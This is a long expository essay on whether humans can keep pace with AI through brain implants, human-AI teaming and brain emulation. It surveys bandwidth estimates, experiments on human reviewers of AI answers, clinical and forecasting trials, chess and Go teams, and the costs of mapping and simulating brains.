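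That is about the current record. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that one of its participants had reached 11.32 bits per second, up from the company's previous best of 10.39. Neuralink's figure for a healthy person using a mouse is 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which collects the company's announcements. All these numbers come from Neuralink, and Chip.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* used another kind of test and measured only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse, and less than 0.5 with Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery.

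One Neuralink participant reached 75 words per minute for speech in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8 percent, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) ("Neuralink has connected the AI agent Grok to a neural interface for controlling a computer by thought"). In 2023, a team in San Francisco reported 78 words per minute, but about a quarter of the words were wrong.

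| Task | Best rate with an implant | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 11.3 bits per second | 8 to 10 bits per second (Neuralink's figure) |
| Typing | 40 words per minute, with imagined finger movements | 51 on average, 120 for an advanced typist |
| Speaking | 75 words per minute | 160 for a clear lecture |

These rates greatly help people who can't move or speak, but a healthy person would gain almost nothing from them, because even the best implant is about half as fast as talking to a computer.

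### Whether the link is the bottleneck

Musk has larger ambitions for Neuralink. He thinks people can't keep up with AI because "we have a bandwidth problem" and their fingers are too slow. He argues that a much faster interface would let people live in symbiosis with AI.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, call this "the Musk illusion". They estimate that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second, however they express themselves. An advanced typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, because a reader who knows the preceding text can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore

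$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

In other words, as they told The Transmitter, the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

Other tasks that involve little or no movement give similar results. A record-breaking speedcuber looked at a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 12 per second. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds means taking in 18 bits per second. The cube is an especially useful test of Musk's argument because blindfolded solvers spend about as long looking at it as turning it. If slow hands were the bottleneck, the looking should take far less time.

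The senses take in far more information than the brain acts on. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in an eye can transmit 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve passes on at most about 100 million of these, and the brain acts on about one bit in every hundred million that the eye detects. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

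The figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister's list runs from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The result also depends on what a researcher counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites 39 bits per second for speech measured by its sounds and 13 for speech measured by its words. If the true limit were 50 bits per second, a perfect interface could carry five times as much as Zheng and Meister suppose, but that would still be far from the gains Musk has in mind.

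Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, raises a different objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, even with just 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions and updated ten times a second. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei similarly told Zimmer (2024), of The New York Times, that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that control the body, although he found the argument strong for conscious tasks. Both are right about the body, but 465 bits per second is an overestimate because joint positions are largely predictable from one moment to the next. An AI also doesn't need a person's balance corrections to know what that person wants.

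Although Angle sells implants, he accepts that people may make decisions at only tens of bits per second. He argues that an interface still has to record much more than that, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. This is a good reason to build implants with more electrodes, but it doesn't show that their users would have more information to communicate.

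Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes between what the electrodes record, what software can decode from it, and what the person means to express. A higher-bandwidth link might detect five candidate words in a person's mind before the person settles on one. Sending all five to a computer would increase the data rate but make the message less clear, and the person would have to confirm the right word, which takes thought. Jiang allows that people may form plans internally faster than their behaviour reveals, but nobody has measured this.

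A writer who drafts 2,000 words in an eight-hour day would need only 39 minutes to type them at the average speed of 51 words per minute, and spends the rest of the day thinking, reading and revising. Even an interface that transferred finished sentences instantly would make the writer only 9 percent faster.

The case for a better link is stronger from computer to brain, because models can already write faster than people can read. *Leverage Laws* (2026) estimates that a person can tell an AI at most about 20 bits per second, the rate of speech, but expects more room for improvement in what an AI can show a person. A good diagram can convey in seconds what would take pages of prose. This doesn't require surgery, because the optic nerve already carries millions of times more data than people use. The AI's problem is choosing what to show.

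The brain can do a great deal of computation while putting out very little information. A chess program may examine a billion positions before choosing one of 30 legal moves, an output of about five bits. Similarly, a person who glances at a scan and says "it's cancer" has done an enormous amount of processing to produce a very short message. A link that only carries finished messages can't speed up that processing, but one that contributed to the processing itself might.

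### Loading knowledge

People could also gain from an interface that put knowledge straight into their heads. Yudkowsky and Soares are doubtful in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another online supplement to their book. They point out that screens already get information from the internet into the brain. The eyes take in words well, and keyboards and mice are hard to beat for output. To improve on reading, an interface would have to connect new knowledge properly with the beliefs and skills a person already has, and scientists are far from knowing the brain's "data format" for these.

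Brains can't swap knowledge the way copies of an AI model can, because two people who both know French store it in different connections between different neurons. A device that wrote French into someone's brain would need to find the right connections and change them without damaging whatever else they help to store. Electrodes can make neurons fire, but nobody knows how to use them to set many chosen connections to chosen strengths. Neuralink's success in moving a decoder between two people is encouraging, but that task was much simpler because it relied on hand movements that everyone shares, such as left and right, rather than on memories, which differ from person to person.

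Physical skills add a further complication because they also depend on the body. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose skill depends on hand size, muscle strength and years of correcting errors by ear. The same pattern of brain activity would produce wrong notes in somebody with shorter fingers. Jiang thinks stimulation could make practice more effective but not replace it.

However, engineers might not need to decode everything. With cochlear implants, they supplied a crude but consistent signal, and the brain learned to interpret it without anyone translating sound into the brain's own format. A brain might likewise learn to use a stream of signals from a machine. This possibility is the best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, though learning this way takes months of experience, which direct loading was supposed to avoid.

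### Extra cortex

Kurzweil hopes to make computers part of the brain's own processing. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he proposes using tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain that supports language and planning, to artificial layers in the cloud. He compares this with the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors, which he thinks made language and science possible. The new layers, however, would not have to fit inside a skull.

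The connection between the two halves of the brain gives some idea of what this might require. About 200 million nerve fibres join them. If each carries 10 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's estimate for a typical neuron in the cortex, the total is two billion bits per second. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 200,000 fibres. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled roughly every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, a 200,000-fold increase would take more than 120 years. Better-funded companies might go faster, and Angle suggests that some brain areas may hold condensed signals that need much less data. Distance is a smaller problem. A signal in optical fibre can travel to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and back in ten milliseconds, about as long as many signals take to cross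 from one half of the brain to the other.

Even with enough connections, somebody would need to know which neurons to connect, what the extra circuits should compute, and how to return the results in a form the brain can use. An implant that supplies "391" whenever its owner wonders what 17 × 23 is would save them a few seconds with a calculator. To be part of the person's thinking, its arithmetic would have to be as available to them as their own knowledge, so that they might see 391 on a door and notice, without asking, that it isn't prime. Current implants don't do this, and neuroscientists can't yet describe how the brain makes its own knowledge available in this way.

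Brain tissue might be easier to integrate than silicon because it already uses spikes and forms its own connections. Biologists can grow stem cells into *brain organoids*, lumps of human brain tissue a few millimetres across. In 2022, Sergiu Pașca's team at Stanford reported transplanting organoids into newborn rats, where they grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere. Some of the human neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers, and activating the tissue with light could influence the rats' behaviour. The experiment showed that added tissue can join a very young brain, but not that it makes an animal more intelligent.

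Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares organoids with electronic interfaces in a formal model. The brain has a processing capacity Φ<sub>H</sub>, and either technology adds an amount ΔΦ that can grow without limit. Kitamura requires that a person's own brain tissue do any processing that determines whether the person really consents to a decision. With an electronic interface, the information exchanged with the machine can't exceed what the brain can handle:

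$$I_{\text{flow}} \le \Phi_H$$

The person's capacity for genuine consent stays below a fixed limit however powerful the machine becomes, and Kitamura concludes that interfaces alone can't keep up with AI. Organoids raise the limit because the added tissue counts as part of the brain, but larger organoids put the person's identity at greater risk. Kitamura favours combining interfaces and organoids.

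The model helps show where an electronic interface reaches its limit, but it assumes that unlimited growth is possible without showing that it is. The slow nerve fibres that limit a larger brain would also limit a brain with organoids attached. Tissue no better than the original would have to weigh 1.4 million tonnes and consume 20 gigawatts to do a billion times the processing of one brain.

### What the person would contribute

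By Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, a brain connected to a single H100 chip would do half of the combined computation. With a thousand chips, it would do 0.1%. In a merged system a billion times more powerful than a brain, it would do a billionth.

A person's share of the computation can understate their role, because a small part of a system can decide what a large part does. In a prototype that Neuralink tested with a man who has ALS, he thinks the words "Hey, Neuralink" and states a task, and xAI's Grok takes control of the computer and carries it out. Grok would do nothing without his request, but it does nearly all the work. He only chooses the task, much as a taxi passenger only chooses the destination.

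This arrangement works as long as the person can judge what to ask for and whether the result is right. It works less well as the machine speeds up. If a person can settle ten yes-or-no questions a second and the AI settles a million, the person decides at most one in 100,000 of them. The person could still keep the most important decisions, but would increasingly depend on the AI to identify them. Delegation can also take away things people wanted to do themselves. Angle notes that many paralysed people would rather control a robotic arm than have an AI pour beer into their mouths.

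The fairest measure of whether connecting a brain to a computer closes the gap in ability is how much worse the combined system would perform without the person. Someone whose brain did a billionth of the computation could still be indispensable if they provided information the machine couldn't get any other way, such as what they wanted. If the machine did just as well at curing diseases or proving theorems with the brain disconnected, the person would benefit from superintelligence without having become more capable. People who work with an AI through a keyboard can already make this comparison by checking how well the AI does without them.

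## What people add when they work with a stronger AI

Working with an AI through a keyboard is the only modern form of augmentation that many people already use, so researchers have been able to test whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone.

### When it pays to overrule the AI

Suppose an AI answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and a person then reviews the answer. The person turns correct answers into wrong ones at a rate *a* and wrong answers into correct ones at a rate *b*. The pair is right with probability

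$$p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b,$$

which is higher than *p* only if

$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An AI that is right 95 percent of the time gives 950 correct answers and 50 wrong ones in a thousand. If a reviewer fixes half of the wrong answers but spoils 5 percent of the correct ones, the pair gains 25 correct answers and loses 47 or 48, so it does worse than the AI alone. To improve on the AI's accuracy, reviewers have to be more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one.

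| AI's accuracy | *b*/*a* must exceed | Correct answers a reviewer can afford to spoil, if they fix half the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1 in 8 |
| 95% | 19 | 1 in 38 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 in 198 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1 in 1,998 |

As the AI improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same goes from helping to doing harm. Each time the AI halves its error rate, the required ratio roughly doubles, so augmentation that doubled a reviewer's ratio would offset only one halving. The possible gain also shrinks. Even a perfect reviewer can add only a tenth of a percentage point to the accuracy of an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time.

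Reviewers can do better if they know which answers are most likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI that is right 95 percent of the time flags the 10 percent of its answers it is least sure of, and only 70 percent of those are right. The flagged answers then contain 60 percent of its errors, and a reviewer who checks only them needs a ratio of 2.3. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with several AIs that were each right 66 percent of the time. A person and an AI working together were more likely to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone when the AI's confidence was a better guide to its errors.

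### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, but 0.23 below the better of the person or the AI alone. Pairs scored 0.46 standard deviations above the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

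They illustrate this with an experiment in which an AI was 73 percent accurate at two tasks. People were 55 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and 69 percent accurate with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people were 81 percent accurate on their own and 90 percent accurate with the AI. The required ratio was 2.7 for both tasks. To reach 90 percent, the bird-watchers must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors, even if they never changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

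*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappears when only studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted, which might mean that people were learning to work with AI. A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), makes this less likely. It pooled 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, and the shortfall drops to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers. Still, the direction of the results matches that of the earlier analysis, which people carried out by hand.

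Both analyses compare final scores, but Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected enough data in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* to work out *a* and *b*. They put 3,957 questions to AI models and to panels of three paid online raters. Many of the questions were about overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was safe. Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time and the panels 62.5 percent. The panels were right on 37 percent of the questions Sonnet got wrong, and wrong on about 24 percent of those it got right. The ratio of these two rates is 1.5, below the 1.9 needed.

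The panels and Sonnet made such different mistakes that someone who always picked the right answer when either gave it would have scored 78 percent. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data and methods for choosing automatically. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

Giving the raters help didn't reliably solve the problem. When they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, they spoiled fewer correct answers but also corrected only 21 percent of its errors, and the ratio fell to about 1.3. Splitting each question into smaller ones with Google's Gemini worked slightly better. The ratio was about 2.0, just over the 1.7 needed, and the panels scored about a point higher than Gemini. These comparisons are observational, so the help may not explain all of the difference.

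*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, found a wider gap between people and AI. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9 percent, and the majority answer of human raters scored 49.9 percent. Choosing between the two answers by confidence gave 69.3 percent. The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify those questions.

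### Doctors

Trials with doctors are a fairer test than studies of online raters, who are not experts. In a trial published in 2024, researchers randomly assigned 50 American doctors to use either the usual reference sources alone or those sources and GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent for their diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

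Doctors have since made better use of AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors should consult an AI before or after forming their own opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors did better with either approach than with conventional resources, but that doctors and AI together were not shown to outperform the AI alone.

A more recent trial better shows what doctors could add. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had 101 American generalists write treatment plans for cases that real doctors had referred to specialists. Each doctor did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone, mainly because the doctors left out good advice the AI had given them. If they had included it, their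 plans would have beaten both the AI's and the ones they actually wrote. It is easier to contribute to a treatment plan than to a single diagnosis, because a plan is a list, and doctors can add something the AI missed without deleting anything it got right.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) studied over 100,000 scans that nearly 400 radiologists checked for blood clots in the lungs in everyday practice. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12 percent by the second year. When they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54 percent of the follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some real clots.

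The falling rejection rate could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the AI, or that they were checking its work less carefully. Experiments give some reason to suspect the second explanation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites one in which wrong suggestions presented as an AI's cut radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. In another, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. If people check less as an AI improves, *b* falls while the required ratio rises.

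### Forecasters

AI advice also helps people predict events. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people six forecasting questions. Those who could consult a GPT-4-based assistant were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. This comparison doesn't show whether people improved on the AI's own forecasts.

Forecasts have an advantage over diagnoses, because people can average them instead of choosing one. If neither forecaster is biased and their errors are independent, the best weighted average has an expected squared error of

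$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{e_{AI}}+\dfrac{1}{e_{H}}}$$

where *e<sub>AI</sub>* and *e<sub>H</sub>* are the expected squared errors of the AI and the person. A person whose typical error is three times the AI's still reduces the squared error by 10 percent. At thirty times, the reduction is about 0.1 percent.

In practice, human and AI forecasts draw on much of the same news and share some errors. A person whose typical error is thirty times the AI's can improve a weighted average of their forecasts only if the correlation between their errors is below 1/30. If the correlation is higher, the best weight for the person's forecast is zero.

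### Programmers

In early trials of AI coding tools, developers finished set tasks 21 to 56 percent faster in controlled experiments, but experienced open-source developers were 19 percent slower in a large field study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company had set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer.

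The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. For AI's own effect, He and colleagues prefer a smaller estimate of 1.46 times, which excludes changes that affected all developers in the same month. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the true effect remains uncertain. Even the larger figure is only about one doubling, and it measures output rather than ability.

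By the end, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes as a result, but the reversal rate can miss subtle defects and code that is hard to maintain.

The best evidence that people still matter comes from OpenAI, which has some of the strongest models. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers also set priorities and decided which results to pursue. The company doesn't report how many of these tasks would have failed without the interventions, some of which may have supplied a forgotten detail rather than corrected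 a mistake. Possibly almost half of the successful tasks in this group needed no intervention.

### Contributions that don't require a better mind

A person who supplies a missing detail isn't reviewing the AI's reasoning, so the calculation about overruling it doesn't apply in the same way. A nurse, for example, may know that a patient has stopped taking her tablets. If the nurse overrules the AI only when she has such information, she will rarely replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and she can improve on even a very accurate AI's answers. But once she types the fact in, the AI can use it too. She can contribute facts like this without being as capable as the AI.

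People also decide what they want. An AI might plan a couple's holiday far better than they could, but the plan succeeds only if they enjoy it. Even if the AI becomes very good at predicting what they will like, their reactions determine whether the prediction was right.

People can also do a different part of the work. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs did better when they divided the labour, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Suppose an AI can make 100 phone calls or write 1,000 letters in an hour, while a person can make one call or write one letter. If the person makes one call, the AI has time to write ten more letters, so the pair gets more done than the AI alone, even though the AI is faster at both tasks.

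In this example, the person's help increases the number of letters written in an hour by 1 percent. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster at both tasks, a call handled by the person still frees the AI to write ten more letters, but that is 0.01 percent of what it can write in an hour. If running more copies of the AI costs less than the person's time, nobody will have a financial reason to divide the work this way.

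### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that came to outplay them. In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers apparently removed much of Kasparov's advantage, which came partly from his skill at calculation.

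Freestyle tournaments later allowed any combination of people and programs. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one with ordinary computers, finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were good at running several programs and investigating the positions where the programs disagreed, since those were where a program was most likely to be wrong.

Programs were already about as strong as the best players by then, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. But teams stayed competitive for years. In a 2014 tournament, they reportedly won 53 games while programs playing alone won 42. A program without human help reportedly won a similar event in 2017. Skilled people therefore seem to have added something for roughly a decade after machines overtook them, but a few tournaments aren't enough to tell exactly when that ended.

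Correspondence chess is little help in dating it. Players may use programs and spend days on a move, and nearly every game at the highest level is now drawn, whether or not the person has improved on the program's moves.

Even a much weaker player can occasionally know of a weakness in a machine's play. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games of Go against a leading program by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. Researchers had discovered the weakness by training a second program to search for it. Until the developers fixed it, a person who knew about it could have added a great deal to the first program's play by overruling it in just those positions.

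### Learning from stronger programs

People can also improve by studying a better player. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a modern Go program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality had changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began to try more previously unrecorded moves. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was greatest early in the game, so some of it may come from memorised openings.

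No one has measured how much of the gap this closed, but it was probably a small part. In January 2018 Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, lost to Tencent's program Fine Art despite a head start of two stones. DeepMind rated the AlphaGo that beat Lee at 3,739 Elo points and the strongest AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, at 5,185. Lee lost his match 4–1, which implies he was about 240 points weaker than the version he played. A player of his strength who had since improved enough to match that version would have closed about a seventh of the gap to AlphaGo Zero, and could still expect to win only one game in 4,000 against AlphaGo Zero.

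Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people more directly, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the moves it preferred from weaker alternatives. They discarded ideas that were already common in human games, and any that a second program couldn't learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then solved a set of puzzles and studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. All four did better on a new set of puzzles afterward.

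AlphaZero had therefore discovered some ideas that the best players didn't know but could learn. Four people are too few to show how large the benefit is, and better puzzle scores may not lead to more wins. The researchers also chose ideas because they were teachable, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's advantage people could learn.

### Losing practice

Using AI can also make people worse at doing a task without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on a Polish study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, some in the three months before their clinics began using AI for other colonoscopies and some in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent before to 22.4 percent after. The researchers didn't assign the doctors or patients at random, so a change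 in which patients came might explain part of the fall.

A trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils is stronger evidence, though it concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. Pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher during practice than pupils without it, but 17 percent lower than them in a later exam without AI. Setting up GPT-4 to give hints instead of answers largely removed this harm.

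This may explain why Go players improved while the Polish doctors apparently got worse. Professionals study with a program between games but choose their own moves in serious games. The doctors worked with an AI that pointed out growths, which may have given them less reason to search. Losing a skill does little harm if the AI is always available and nearly always right, just as few people suffer from being slow at long division. But a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided will probably notice fewer of the ones the AI misses.

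## Copying a brain into a computer

Brain emulation is the only form of augmentation that would remove the brain's limits on speed, memory and copying. People who work with an AI still think at the speed of their own neurons, and so would people with implants or edited genes. Emulation would replace those neurons with a computer simulation, which could run as fast as its hardware allowed and use more memory than fits in a skull. Anyone with enough computers could also start a second copy.

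After a workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom drew up a detailed plan for brain emulation, which they described as potentially a radical form of human enhancement (*Whole brain emulation*, 2008). Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues surveyed the field again in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Both groups distinguish an emulation, which produces a brain's outputs by the same internal steps, from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might write just like the diarist, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

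### From tissue to a working model

Current methods of mapping every connection in a brain work only on dead tissue, so the first step is to preserve the brain. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation gave a prize to a team led by Robert McIntyre for preserving a whole pig brain with its connections apparently intact. The method begins by pumping a chemical fixative through the blood vessels, which is fatal. A machine then cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each slice. Software follows every neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which.

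| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | all | about half | basic movement in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | all | tens of thousands | feeding and grooming circuits |
| Young zebrafish | about 100,000 | all scanned, tracing unfinished | about 80% | eye movements and some swimming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2%) | up to a million | cortex, with estimated wiring |
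| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre (0.00007%) | thousands at best | brain-sized networks, with estimated wiring |

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Software found the connections, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, people had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells when the map was published.

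The next step is to work out how each neuron behaves. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome leaves out how much current each connection passes, how long a signal takes to cross it and how readily each neuron fires. Images provide some clues. For example, Simone Holler and colleagues showed in 2021 that larger connections in mouse cortex are reliably stronger. In small animals, researchers can also record the neurons at work and adjust a model until it matches the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues think a full recording of this kind will never be possible for a human brain. They hope instead to learn the rules by which structure determines behaviour from worms, fish and flies, and then apply them to a human scan.

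The rules may not carry over from flies to mammals. Mineault points out that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes far more of a mammal's cortex. Learning also accounts for much of what distinguishes one person from another, so flies are a poor test of what matters most in copying a particular person.

Still, wiring alone can predict some of a fly's behavior surprisingly well. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated about 127,000 neurons with identical properties. They set the strength of each connection by counting synapses and tuned a single number for the entire brain. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube also became active. Of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91 percent matched experiments on real flies. But the simulated neurons stay silent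 unless stimulated, and the model leaves out most of the brain's slower chemical signals.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete fly brain to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that Eon had published its brain model, which came from Shiu's paper, but not the new part, the connection to the body. (Shiu owns shares in Eon and also co-wrote the 2025 survey.) Later that year, hobbyists used a new map of a male fly's nervous system to make virtual flies play video games. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. He found that most of them didn't run the full loop from senses to movement, and that the fly in one could play a single track of the rhythm game Beat Saber but failed on others.

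Simulations can already match the human brain in size. In 2023 Lu and colleagues ran one with 86 billion neurons, but they estimated its wiring from brain scans with a resolution of 3 millimetres. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a German team has shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can handle a network as large as the human cortex. He also quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny, who objects that a simulation doesn't reproduce the brain just by matching its size.

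Another approach is to build a "digital twin" of a living person. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports a review's prediction that such twins will combine detailed maps of small regions with statistics and whole-brain scans. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covers a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. If memories depend on individual connections between neurons, as most neuroscientists think, a twin that fills the gaps between detailed maps with averages would be a plausible human being but not a copy of the person it was modeled on.

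Finally, testers have to compare the emulation with the original. In a test called ZAPBench, a model is given ten seconds of activity from a young zebrafish's brain and has to predict the next thirty seconds for each of more than 70,000 neurons. No one will have such a recording of a human brain, so testers would have to judge the emulation by what it says and does. A good imitation might also pass that kind of test.

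### What a human brain would take

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, each cubic millimetre contains 10<sup>15</sup> points. With two bytes per point, the images would fill

$$1.2\times10^{6} \times 10^{15} \times 2 = 2.4\times10^{21}\ \text{bytes,}$$

or 2.4 zettabytes. That is about 120 million hard drives of 20 terabytes each, although the best compression methods could reduce it to around a million. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 electron microscopes would need a decade to take the pictures.

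People could never check the tracing of a whole human brain by hand. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron in the human sample, and at that rate 86 billion neurons would take 150 million working years. But estimated costs are falling quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by one of the 2025 survey's lead authors, suggests that $100 million and five years could be enough for a mouse. The savings would come from swelling the tissue so that light microscopes can see its connections, giving neurons different colours, and using AI to correct the tracing. At the same cost per neuron, a human connectome would cost about $120 billion. The essay predicts the first human emulation within a few decades, but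 nobody has yet mapped even a mouse brain for $100 million.

The computation is harder to estimate because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. The 2008 roadmap's figures ranged from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s. The low end matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think that emulating a human brain at a moderate level of detail would need a cluster comparable to xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 H100 chips. Memory is a large part of the problem. They estimate 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron. If human neurons need the same, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of 16,000 to 32,000 H100s.

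Even this estimate leaves out the lasting changes in connections that store new memories. An emulation without these changes would be like a patient with severe amnesia, and running it faster would be of little use.

### A year of thought in nine hours

Suppose engineers solve these problems and run an emulation a thousand times faster than a living brain. A year contains about 8,766 hours, so a year of thought would take

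$$\frac{8{,}766}{1{,}000} \approx 8.8\ \text{hours.}$$

An emulation running about 1,000 times faster than a human brain would get through a forty-year career in about two weeks. It would need a virtual body and surroundings that ran as fast, and probably other emulations for company, because a human friend who took a minute to reply would seem to take nearly 17 hours. Research that depended on laboratory experiments would still have to wait for them.

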